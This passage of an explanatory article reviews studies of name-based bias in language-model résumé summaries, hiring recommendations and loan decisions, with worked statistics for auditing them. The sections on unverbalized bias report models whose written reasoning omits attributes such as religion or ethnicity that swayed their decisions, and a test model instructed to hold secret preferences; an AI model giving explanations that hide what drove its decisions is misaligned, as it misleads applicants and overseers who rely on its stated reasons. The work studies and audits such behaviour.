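The researchers checked the first three sentences with MiniCheck, a model that estimates how likely a document is to support a given sentence. Support was high throughout, though weaker for the third sentence than the first. One of the researchers read 50 third sentences with low scores and judged 40 to be fair paraphrases, seven to be slight embellishments and three to be inventions. The models therefore rarely made things up, regardless of the candidate's name.

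But a summary can be fully supported and still leave out the candidate's best achievement. To examine what the summaries included, the researchers trained a classifier to label each sentence as analytical, managerial, operational or social. The share of sentences in any category differed between names by at most 1.5 percentage points, and by less than one point for every model except Qwen.

This measure is too coarse to show which task a model picked. One example résumé includes "Supervise computer programmers" and "Coordinate installation of software system", which probably both count as managerial. If the summaries included the first task for men and the second for women, the men would look like leaders, but the category shares would not change. A sentence that combined several tasks also got only one label. Because the researchers compared overall shares, changes in opposite directions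 would have cancelled out.

They concluded that the facts stayed largely stable and that names mainly affected the judgement. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they tested the two halves differently. They checked the kinds of task for average differences between groups, but checked the judging sentence for large changes in either direction. Average differences in the judging sentence were also close to zero. Wording was the only thing they compared with reruns in all four sentences, and in the open models the third sentence changed at least as much as the fourth. The third sentence may have mentioned different facts or just described the same facts in different words. Every task in the résumés is numbered, so recording which tasks each summary mentions would settle this.

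### Large shifts in the judging sentence

For the fourth sentence, the researchers measured agency with a classifier from the earlier work on reference letters, and subjectivity with a word list. Both scores run from 0 to 1. They then set a threshold for each model, τ, that only 5% of reruns exceeded, and calculated:

ratio = share of name swaps that changed the score by more than τ ÷ share of reruns that did

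A ratio of 1 means that large changes were no more common with a new name than with the same one. For each model, the table gives the agency results for the pair of groups with the highest ratio.

| Model | Average change on a rerun | Average change on a name swap | Ratio for large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.025 | 0.048 | 1.93 |
| Llama | 0.036 | 0.063 | 1.76 |
| Qwen | 0.054 | 0.077 | 1.51 |
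| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.081 | 1.06 |

In the open models, large changes were therefore up to twice as common after name swaps as after reruns. GPT-4o-mini stayed near its noise floor only because that floor was so high. Its agency scores changed about as much on a rerun as the other models' did on a name swap. A candidate is no less likely to get an unlucky summary from GPT-4o-mini than from the other models, although their name has little to do with it.

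The large changes also had no clear direction. With Gemma, the highest ratio was between Asian men and White women, where the man's sentence was much more agentic in about 5% of cases and the woman's in another 5%. Subjectivity followed the same pattern, with ratios up to 1.98 for Gemma and 1.06 for GPT-4o-mini.

A large difference in score doesn't always reflect a large difference in meaning. Llama wrote two almost identical sentences about an electrical engineer, one of which added that the person's abilities were "key responsibilities of the role". That phrase raised the subjectivity score from 0 to 1. A pair about a would-be chief executive differed more. The sentence under an Asian woman's name mentioned the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board and communicate well, and scored 0.08 for agency. The one under a Black man's name mentioned staff management, organisational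 development and "fiscal accountability", and scored 0.90. The two sentences mention different parts of the job, so even the sentence that gives the judgement involves some selection of evidence.

### From summaries to hiring scores

To see whether these differences could affect a decision, the researchers had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, play a hiring manager and rate each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The judges read either the original résumé, only the fourth sentence of the summary, or the full summary. The researchers then supposed that an employer interviews everybody who scores at least 6, and calculated how often two names would lead to different decisions:

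flip rate = k(8 − k) ÷ 28

Here k is the number of names, out of eight, that reach the threshold. Eight names make 28 pairs, of which k(8 − k) have one name on each side of the threshold. If three names pass, the flip rate is 3 × 5 ÷ 28, or 54%. If all eight pass or all eight fail, it is zero. The next table gives the averages over 5,000 matched groups, using summaries from Gemma, whose judging sentences had varied most with the name.

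| Judge | Text it read | Flip rate | Groups with scores at least 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 4.4% | 8.3% |

Scores were least stable when the judge had only the fourth sentence, which gives the judgement. But few recruiters would read that sentence alone, and full summaries were about as stable as résumés. The fourth sentence may still affect the scores of full summaries somewhat. In the tenth of groups where that sentence varied most in agency, 15.2% of full summaries had scores at least two points apart under the GPT-4o-mini judge, compared with 5.1% in the other groups. The researchers interpret this as the judgement affecting how the judge reads the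 facts. Another possible explanation is that the first three sentences varied more in those groups.

No group scored meaningfully higher than the others when the judges read summaries. Average fit scores for the eight groups were within 0.04 points of each other for the fourth sentence and within 0.02 for the full summary. Some tests on the fourth sentence were nominally significant, but the differences were negligible. Among the most unstable cases, no group scored highest or lowest more often than expected by chance.

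When the GPT-4o-mini judge read the résumés, by contrast, Black and Hispanic women scored highest on average (5.66) and White men lowest (5.50), probably because only the résumé shows the name. This direction may be typical of newer models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later for which they had complete results on sex either favoured women or showed no gap.

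The flip rates in the table have no baseline from reruns, so we don't know how many decisions would have flipped with the name unchanged. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) show in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* that reruns alone can account for most of a model's flip rate. They had models answer yes-or-no questions about call-centre workers' performance, and changed details such as the worker's name, past scores or politeness. DeepSeek-R1's answers flipped 10.88% of the time, but they also flipped 9.00% of the time when nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 4's flipped 5.41% of the time, against a baseline of 1.33%. DeepSeek-R1 had twice the flip rate, but its rate was only 1.88 percentage points above its baseline, compared with 4.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.

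### Unstable with or without a new name

Nghiem and colleagues checked how far instability under name swaps overlapped with instability on reruns in the judging sentence. They counted a matched group as unstable under name swaps if the largest of its 28 differences between names exceeded τ, and as unstable on reruns if the largest of its eight differences between runs exceeded τ. Of the groups that were unstable under name swaps, 72% to 88% were also unstable on reruns, depending on the model and the measure. If the two were unrelated, the figure would have been about 20%.

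So most extreme cases involve a résumé and a posting for which the model's judgement varied even when the name stayed the same. An employer could summarise each résumé twice under the same name and have a person review any whose summary changes a lot, without anybody needing to know a candidate's race or sex. But a single rerun would flag only about 5% of cases and miss most of those that are sensitive to the name. The overlap of 72% to 88% comes from reruns under all eight names, which together flagged about a fifth of cases.

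Some groups would fall into the other 12% to 28% even if names had no effect, because a name swap had 28 chances to exceed the threshold and a rerun had only eight. The researchers nevertheless describe this remainder as a minor destabilising effect. GPT-4o-mini had the largest remainder for agency, at 28%, although names barely affected it, while Gemma, which names affected most, had 18%. The ratios for large changes are better evidence that names had an effect.

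### Whether instability is bias

Nghiem and colleagues argue that this is unfair even though no group loses on average, because a candidate's score should not depend on their name. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Prejudice and Volatility*, had already proposed a way to count both kinds of difference. They studied which sex a model associates with an occupation, and defined a stereotype as:

s = p ÷ p\* − 1

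Here p is the probability that the model gives to one sex and p\* is the fair probability, 0.5. They took the stronger of the two stereotypes in each sentence and averaged it over many sentences to get the total risk of discrimination. Prejudice is what remains if the stereotypes are averaged first, so that opposite ones cancel. Volatility is the rest:

volatility = total risk − prejudice

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a doctor is a man in half of sentences and a 20% chance in the other half. Every sentence contains a stereotype of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = 0.6, about either men or women, so the total risk is 0.6. The stereotypes cancel on average, so prejudice is zero and all of the risk is volatility. If the model always gave 80%, the total risk would be the same, but all of it would be prejudice. Prejudice made up most of the risk in the 12 older models that Liu and colleagues tested,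 whereas nearly all of the difference in the résumé summaries is instability.

The main objection to calling this bias is that the race or sex suggested by the name may be irrelevant. Gemma gave exactly the same agency score on 77% of reruns. When a model is that consistent, almost any edit to the prompt will change its output more than a rerun does. Nghiem's team found that swaps between races caused large changes more often than swaps within a race, and attributed this to the contrast between groups. But they gave everyone of the same race the same surname. A swap from a White woman to a White man changed only the first name, while a swap to a Black man also changed Schwartz to Washington. Large changes could be more common between races because two words changed instead of one.

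Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* why a rerun may be too weak a baseline. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to medical exam questions 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's sex, and 14.1% of the time when they only reworded a sentence. They also retested two Llama models on decisions about patients' care, after changing the patient's sex or the style of the text. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the decisions changed more than they did in reruns. In 12 of those 14, they did not change significantly more than they did after a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text.

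The study used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects, and a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning. But its method can detect a real bias. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered Qwen3-32B's odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%, although the model's final answer rarely changed.

The obvious test for the résumé summaries is to swap names within a group. If changing Emily to Anne alters the judgement as much as changing Emily to Lakisha, the model is sensitive to names but not to race. I would reserve "bias" for differences that are larger than those from within-group swaps or that favour a group. Unstable judgements can still harm candidates, particularly if many employers use the same model, because it could repeat the same mistake for each of them.

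### Names, typos and line breaks

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on software that ranks résumés, but not on summaries. They used 525 artificial résumés and 1,175 from a public dataset. The first names were ones associated with Black or White men or women, and the surname was always Williams.

In their work on summaries, they compared six models on five measures: reading ease, reading time, positivity, subjectivity and regard (how favourably a text portrays a group). For each measure and pair of groups, they ran a paired t-test:

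t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of pairs)

They counted a difference as meaningful if the test was significant after a false discovery rate correction. Like the permutation test, this test detects only directional differences. Significance is also a poor guide to the size of a difference. With 525 pairs, an average difference of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a t of 0.1 × √525 = 2.3, which passes the usual uncorrected threshold of about 2.

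Up to 20% of the tests found a difference by race, compared with at most 3% by sex. The paper later mistakenly describes the 20% as a share of candidates whom the models portray less favourably, but a test can be significant even if most candidates' summaries barely change. In some versions, the researchers also added awards and clubs to suit the candidate's identity, such as mentoring for Black Girls Code, so those summaries were based on different facts.

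To test whether the five measures mattered to readers, six recruitment experts were shown pairs of summaries that had been made to differ, for example in whether they included figures. Most of the experts had preferences, and all five measures differed between the summaries. This shows that the measures respond to differences that experts care about, but not that experts would notice the smaller differences between races. None of the measures records which facts a summary includes.

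The ranking software converts each résumé and job posting into numbers and puts the most similar résumés first. The researchers measured how often an edit pushed a résumé out of the top places:

exclusion = résumés that drop out of the top n after the edit ÷ n

Changing a name to suggest a different race or sex pushed out 46% of the top five on average. Changing it to another name from the same group had a very similar effect, so most of this sensitivity had nothing to do with race or sex. With Mistral's system, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of the top five. Ten small typos also changed the rankings, though usually less than the spacing change did.

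General fragility doesn't fully explain the results, however. With Mistral's system, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed out 63% of the top five, while the reverse change pushed out only 28%. If the system were merely fragile, the two figures should have been similar. A model can be unstable and also favour one group, and Seshadri and colleagues could distinguish the two effects only because they tested name changes in both directions and included edits unrelated to identity.

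## Reasons given with hiring and loan decisions

Unlike a summary, which only has to describe a candidate, a reason has to explain a decision. Language models can write reasons that are true and relevant but omit the factors that changed the decision. Researchers have checked whether models' reasons mention those factors, and have compared how models word their reasons for women and men.

### Where the warm words came from

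In the study by Keita and colleagues, where salary estimates favoured men, the five models also wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences for each candidate. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés without names, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The models, all old by now, read every version both as a recruiter who relies on intuition under time pressure and has no training in avoiding bias, and as a senior HR expert with fairness training.

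The researchers used a dictionary to calculate what share of the adjectives in each recommendation conveyed warmth or agency. With every model and in both roles, recommendations for women had a higher share of warm adjectives than those for men (by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points) and a lower share of agentic ones (by 0.3 to 2.1 points). A difference of two points is large because warm adjectives are rare. In GPT-4o-mini's recommendations as the ordinary recruiter, they made up 9.2% of adjectives for White women and 6.3% for White men. The agency measure depends heavily on one word, because "strong" made up about two-thirds of all agentic adjectives.

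Race had no such consistent effect. Of 130 comparisons between racial groups in the senior role, 48 were significant, of which 27 fitted the stereotype and 21 went against it.

The differences between women and men largely followed the gendered descriptions in the résumés. Each man's version opened with an adjective such as "decisive" or "strong", and each woman's with one such as "empathetic" or "supportive". Each version also had a phrase about leadership and a sentence about what colleagues thought of the person, such as "caring, supportive, pleasant, and empathetic" for a woman or "confident, ambitious, and result-oriented" for a man. The researchers added these descriptions because people often describe women and men this way.

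To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the name, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and crossed the identity line (name, title and pronouns) with the descriptions:

| | Woman's descriptions | Man's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's identity line | Original female version | New version |
| Man's identity line | New version | Original male version |

Comparing the two rows gives the effect of the identity line, because the descriptions are the same in both, and comparing the two columns gives the effect of the descriptions. These effects add up exactly to the difference between the original versions.

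The next table shows both effects for the ordinary recruiter. Positive numbers mean the man's line or descriptions raised the result. Salary effects are percentages, and the others are percentage points. An asterisk marks results significant after a false discovery correction.

| Model | Salary: identity line | Salary: descriptions | Warmth: identity line | Warmth: descriptions | Agency: identity line | Agency: descriptions |
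|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | +1.03\* | +0.64 | −3.59\* | −0.83 | +1.35\* |
| DeepSeek | +1.47\* | +1.03\* | +0.04 | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.66 |
| Llama | +1.33\* | +2.34\* | −0.35 | −1.60\* | −0.12 | +2.05\* |
| Mistral | +1.19\* | +2.48\* | +0.23 | −5.29\* | +0.21 | +3.77\* |

The identity line had no significant effect on warmth or agency in the ordinary recruiter role. Only one of the 16 estimates across both roles was significant, and it went against the stereotype. GPT-4o-mini, as the senior expert, used slightly fewer agentic adjectives under a man's name. With 300 résumés, the experiment could have missed small effects, but for the ordinary recruiter it rules out effects as large as the gaps in the main study.

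Salary was different. A man's identity line raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three of the four models, even with identical descriptions. (For the senior expert, it did so only in Llama.)

The small experiment did not fully reproduce the main one. Mistral's warmth gap was 5.06 points, compared with 1.03 in the main experiment, and DeepSeek's nearly disappeared, perhaps because the two experiments used different versions of the models. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the identity line and the descriptions, because both effects were measured in the same run.

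### Removing repeated words from both texts

An auditor who can't run a new experiment might instead try to remove the words that a model copied from its source. Keita and colleagues point out that the obvious method, deleting from each recommendation any adjective that appears in that candidate's résumé, creates a gap where none exists.

Suppose a model writes the same sentence about Mark and Claire: "A strong and supportive manager with long and varied experience." Mark's résumé contains the word "strong", and Claire's contains "supportive".

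| What the auditor deletes | Adjectives left for Mark | Adjectives left for Claire |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | strong, supportive, long, varied | strong, supportive, long, varied |
| Words from the candidate's own résumé | supportive, long, varied | strong, long, varied |
| Words from either résumé | long, varied | long, varied |

Before deletion, a quarter of the adjectives are warm and a quarter are agentic for both candidates. After the auditor deletes each candidate's own words from the text about that candidate, a third of Mark's remaining adjectives are warm and none are agentic, while a third of Claire's are agentic and none are warm. The model appears to describe men as warm and women as driven, although it wrote the same sentence for both candidates. If the model had favoured the usual stereotype, this error could have hidden the bias. Deleting the same words from both texts leaves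 no gap between the candidates.

The researchers therefore removed from both recommendations every adjective that appeared in only one of the pair's résumés. To check the method, they replaced every woman's recommendation with a copy of the man's and ran the analysis again. A fair method must measure a gap of exactly zero between identical texts, and theirs did. Anyone who filters words can run this check, since it needs no new model output.

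Removing the words shrank the gaps. For the ordinary recruiter, the warmth gap fell from 1.0–2.3 points to 0–1.3, and the agency gap fell from 0.9–2.1 to 0–0.5. The warmth gap almost disappeared for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, but DeepSeek's was still 70% of its original size.

The warmth that remains after the deletion may still come from the résumé rather than from the model's own stereotype. Suppose Claire's recommendation also called her "kind", a word in neither résumé. The deletion would leave that word in, but the model may have written it because her résumé said "supportive". Deleting words can't distinguish a paraphrase of the résumé from a trait that the model associated with her name, but the crossed experiment can. That experiment doesn't explain DeepSeek's remaining warmth, though, because DeepSeek showed hardly any gap in it. The deletion can also remove too much, since the model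 might have chosen some of the deleted words even if the résumé hadn't contained them.

### Influences that models do not cite

The reason given for a decision may leave out something that influenced it, and counting warm words doesn't detect the omission. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested for such omissions in seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models wrote out their reasoning before each decision on whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student to university.

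The researchers had a language model suggest the attributes to test. For each task, they showed it 30 applications and asked what might sway a biased evaluator, such as sex, religion or writing style. Another model then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested attributes, mainly to exclude those whose two versions also differed in other ways.

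They counted an attribute as an "unverbalized bias" if it met two conditions:

1. It shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain.
2. The reasoning cited it as a justification in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

"Bias" here means any systematic influence, whether or not it is unfair. Some of the attributes found to have an influence, such as fluent English in a loan application, are not protected traits.

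### McNemar's test

For the first condition, the researchers used McNemar's test, which was designed for pairs of yes-or-no outcomes. It ignores every application that got the same decision in both versions, because those pairs say nothing about which version the model prefers. It then compares the flips in each direction:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of applications the model approved only with the attribute, and c is the number it approved only without it. If the attribute makes no difference, each decision that changes is equally likely to go either way, so b and c should be similar.

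Suppose a model judges 1,000 loan applications twice, once with the applicant presented as a woman and once as a man, and makes the same decision both times for 850 of them. Of the other 150, it approves 95 only when the applicant is a woman and 55 only when the applicant is a man. McNemar's test gives a statistic of (95 − 55)² ÷ 150 = 10.7 (p ≈ 0.001). The approval rate is four percentage points higher for women. If the 150 had split evenly, the statistic would have been zero, even though the model had still changed 150 decisions.

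Arcuschin and colleagues tested many attributes, so they divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of attributes in each run. The resulting p-value limit ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.0016, so the invented result would pass in some runs and fail in others.

The researchers reported 52 findings that met both conditions. The confidence intervals for 17 of them include zero, which would normally mean that there may be no effect. But they calculated these intervals with a method for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing. McNemar's test compares each application with itself, so it can detect smaller differences.

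### One debt ratio, two decisions

In the paper's main example, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same debt ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Each would look reasonable to someone who saw only that version, as in the experiments where people chose their reasons to fit the candidate.

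In another example of a difference in framing, a janitor applied for a loan and stated an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called this income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income "a strong income level" and approved the loan.

Either pair could still be a coincidence. The researchers ran each version only once, with a setting that lets a model's answers vary, so some decisions would have flipped without any change to the application. We can estimate how many decisions flipped in each direction from the gap and p-value they published for each attribute.

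| | Religion | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Applications tested | 2,500 | 1,490 |
| Gap in favour of the minority | 3.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Flips in favour of the minority (estimate) | 220 | 120 |
| Flips in favour of the majority (estimate) | 130 | 30 |
| Flipped cases that cited the attribute | 12.4% | 1.7% |

If the 130 flips in favour of the majority religion were due to chance, about 130 of the 220 in the other direction probably were too. Religion would then explain the other 90 or so, so any one flip in favour of the minority is more likely to be due to chance than to religion. The evidence for ethnicity is much stronger, because chance would account for only about 30 of the 120 flips.

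Chance flips also make the 30% threshold harder to interpret. When a decision flips by chance, an explanation that doesn't mention religion hasn't left anything out. If Claude had cited religion in exactly the 90 cases where it mattered, that would be 26% of the 350 flips, and religion would still have counted as uncited. The actual rate of 12.4% is about 43 cases, so religion went uncited in at least half of the 90. For ethnicity, the rate of 1.7% is only two or three cases out of 150, so the explanations clearly omitted ethnicity when it mattered.

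### What the models left out and what they cited

The 52 gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Every uncited difference by sex favoured women, and every such difference by race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Some of these effects are no larger than those of trivial edits. In a check with Gemma 3 12B, signalling that a candidate was Black raised the interview rate by about two points, and so did a more professional email address. Some edits also added content. For example, one signalled race by listing membership of a historically Black fraternity, which an evaluator might value for other reasons.

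The models cited most of the attributes that influenced their decisions. In the loan task, 99 attributes significantly affected the decisions of QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and it cited 96 of them often enough to pass the 30% threshold. A model built on the same base without that training did about as well, citing 104 of 107. But an attribute passes if the explanations cite it in 31% of flipped cases, so an attribute counted as cited can be missing from most of those explanations.

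A test for hidden influences doesn't count those a model openly cites, even if they are large or unfair, so a model that openly favours applicants by race would do well on it. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in its reasoning 79% of the time, so it did not count as hidden. Grok 4.1 Fast openly discussed race far more than the other models. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, it sometimes argued that an applicant's background "adds diversity value".

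Deciding whether an explanation cites something also takes judgement. The researchers used GPT-5 mini for this, and it agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples. Its mistakes were mostly marking a citation where people found none, so the method probably missed some hidden influences. The paper is also inconsistent about explanations that mention a trait only to dismiss it. Its definition counts these as citations, but it later says that counting them is a mistake.

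The 30% threshold also allows exceptions in the other direction, since a preference can count as uncited even if some explanations mention it. In the paper's example of an uncited preference for Spanish speakers, an explanation praises the candidate's bilingualism. QwQ-32B cited Spanish in 11.8% of flipped cases, evidently including this one.

To check their method further, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. So it can find hidden influences, at least strong ones.

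### Realistic prompts and silent reasoning

Arcuschin's team took their résumés from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which had found larger gaps. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, using four different instructions. This worked in simple prompts, where the differences by race and sex were close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

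Adding these details from Meta raised Mistral Small's gap between Black and White candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases that praised diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

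Keita's salary estimates went the other way. The models, prompts and decisions all differed, and nobody has tested which of these explains the contrast.

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the models' explanations, either by searching for related words or by having GPT-4o review them. They then looked more closely at a setting in which Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés, and its reasoning on those never mentioned race or sex as a factor.

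Zero out of 63 is strong evidence that such mentions were rare, though a true rate of up to about 5% could still produce it. Some of the 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, in which case there was nothing to mention. The prompts also included an instruction not to consider race or sex, which may have kept both out of the model's reasoning but not out of its decisions. If so, such an instruction could make the remaining bias harder to find.

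### From a reason to a cause

An explanation of one decision can't show whether race caused it. Changing the application can, and so can changing the model.

Karvonen and Marks did the latter with four open models. A model internally represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. They found the direction in which these numbers differed, on average, between texts about Black and White people, and did the same for men and women. They then set the numbers for every résumé to the midpoint along each direction. For example, if texts about one group averaged 2 along one direction and texts about the other averaged 4, every résumé would get a 3.

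This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the only sign of race was a college affiliation, such as Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown. These results are good evidence that the models' internal representation of race contributed to the gaps. But the change may have had other effects, since it lowered Gemma 3 12B's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points.

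Whether an explanation can influence a decision depends partly on when the model writes it. Keita's team requested the salary and the recommendation separately, so the recommendation could not have affected the salary. When a model reasons before deciding, the reasoning may well affect the decision, as it seems to have done when it removed the gaps of 6 to 9 points. But the reasoning may still omit something that affected the decision. For example, a model could reject an applicant because of their debt ratio without mentioning that their religion affected how serious it considered that ratio.

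Explanations are still useful because they contain claims that people can check. A lender can compare the income given in the explanation with the income on the application. If one janitor's income is described as suspicious, the lender can check whether the model's explanations for similar applicants include the same objection. An explanation that openly cites race is a good reason to investigate, although it may mention race only as irrelevant. The lender can also test a stated reason, such as a high debt ratio, by lowering the ratio and running the application again several times. If the model keeps rejecting the applicant, the debt ratio did not decide the case.

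## Counting which facts are mentioned

An auditor can detect an omission only by knowing which facts the writer had. The invented résumé for an operations manager has twelve numbered facts: six strengths, three weaknesses and three neutral ones. An auditor can therefore record how often a model mentions each fact when the résumé has Mark's name and when it has Claire's.

### Listing the facts first

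The auditor should finalize the list of facts before generating any notes, because a list based on the notes would miss any fact that every note left out.

Several judges who can't see the names then rate each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for the job. If they saw the names, they might decide that training colleagues matters more for Mark than for Claire. Facts they disagree about count as neutral.

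The judges also need written criteria. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had language models grade how serious it would be to lose particular details from a medical note. Without written criteria, two models had an agreement score of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A different pair with written criteria scored 0.66, but they also graded a different set of details.

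Their main experiment shows why to check each fact separately. Models scored pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with a single error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the prompt. When it was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

The models did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Twelve numbered facts are much easier to check than a medical consultation, but a person should still check a sample of the model's labels.

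Reviewers find it harder to agree on whether an omission matters than on whether a fact appears. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that looks for omissions in summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of its suggestions and disagreed on 70, because they had to decide whether each omission was clinically meaningful as well as real. An auditor who records only whether a fact appears doesn't have to judge whether leaving it out matters.

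### Marking each note

The auditor next pairs the résumé with 100 job postings and generates several notes under each name for every posting. The auditor should vary the order of the facts in the résumé between postings but keep it the same for both names, because some models overlook facts in the middle of a long text.

Before anyone marks the notes, the auditor replaces names and pronouns with "the candidate". Each of the twelve facts then gets one of four labels. For the fact that the candidate cut average delivery delays from nine days to four, they might look like this:

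| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The note does not mention delays |
| Mentioned | "More than halved delivery delays" |
| Softened | "Helped with delivery delays" |
| Distorted | "Cut delivery delays from nine days to two" |

Because softening a strength hurts the candidate and softening a weakness helps, the auditor should calculate mention rates twice, once counting softened facts as mentioned and once counting them as omitted. In one of Rickman's pairs of care summaries, the man had "poor mobility" and the woman had "limitations". His mobility problem would count as mentioned both times, but hers would count only the first time.

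The marker has to read the whole note before labelling a fact absent. In the medical notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and deleting one statement often left a trace of the fact elsewhere.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes an automatic alternative, which alters one fact in the source and has a model score how well the same summary fits the original and altered versions. Suppose the résumé says delays fell from nine days to four, and the altered version says nine days to six. A summary that reports the drop to four should fit the altered version less well than the original, while one that never mentions delays should fit both equally well.

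The auditor counts the invented facts in each note separately, because they match nothing on the list, and records whether they are favourable. Predictions such as "should pick it up quickly" are judgements rather than facts, so they belong in a third list.

### One fact in 100 pairs

Suppose we take one note per name for each posting and look only at the $2 million budget. These are invented results:

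| | Claire's note mentions it | Claire's note omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark's note mentions it | 38 | 24 | 62 |
| Mark's note omits it | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The mention-rate gap is the difference between the two mention rates, 62% − 48% = 14 percentage points. It comes entirely from the 34 discordant pairs, in which only one note mentions the budget. If b is the number of pairs where only Mark's note does, c the number where only Claire's does and n the number of pairs, the 95% confidence interval is:

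(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

The 95% confidence interval here is 0.14 ± 1.96 × √32.04 ÷ 100, or about 3 to 25 percentage points, so the gap could be trivial or very large.

McNemar's test, which Arcuschin's team used on loan decisions, also has a version that shows the direction of the difference:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = 14 ÷ √34 = 2.4

If the name made no difference, a z this far from zero would occur about 1.6% of the time. That is fairly good evidence if the auditor chose the fact in advance, but much weaker evidence if the auditor tested all twelve facts and picked the one with the largest gap.

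Pairing the notes by posting makes the estimate more precise. A posting that stresses budgets will lead a model to mention the budget under both names, and comparing notes for the same posting removes this variation between postings. If we treated the notes as two unrelated groups of 100, the interval would widen to about 0 to 28 points.

The additional notes under each name show how often two notes differ by chance. If, for 30 of the 100 postings, only one of two notes about Mark mentioned the budget, most of the 34 differences between the notes about Mark and Claire would probably be due to chance too. The 14-point gap could still be real, because chance differences should favour each name about equally often.

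### From single facts to a whole note

To find out whether the selection as a whole favours somebody, the auditor can calculate a balance for each note:

balance = strengths mentioned ÷ strengths available − weaknesses mentioned ÷ weaknesses available

A note that mentions four of the six strengths and one of the three weaknesses scores 4/6 − 1/3 = 0.33. Claire's original note mentions three strengths and two weaknesses, so it scores 3/6 − 2/3 = −0.17. Mark's mentions three strengths and one weakness, so it scores 3/6 − 1/3 = 0.17. The auditor averages the scores over many notes for each name and compares the averages. A score of zero has no special meaning, since a note that mentions every fact and a note that mentions none both score zero.

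The balance ignores order and length. A second formula can take them into account:

weighted balance = (weight of strengths − weight of weaknesses) ÷ (weight of strengths + weight of weaknesses)

For order, the first fact in a note could get a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. For length, the weight is the number of words about the fact. The table shows the results for the two original notes.

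| Weight given to each fact | Mark | Claire |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| By order | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| By length | 0.33 | −0.30 |

Opening with Claire's gap in employment makes a large difference because the first fact mentioned counts five times as much as the fifth. No natural scale exists for how quickly a reader's attention fades, so an auditor should choose the weights before seeing the notes.

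None of these scores shows which strengths a note mentions. Both notes mention three of the six, but Mark's three make him sound more like a manager. The mention-rate gap for each fact would show this difference if it recurred across many notes.

### Letting people's choices set the weights

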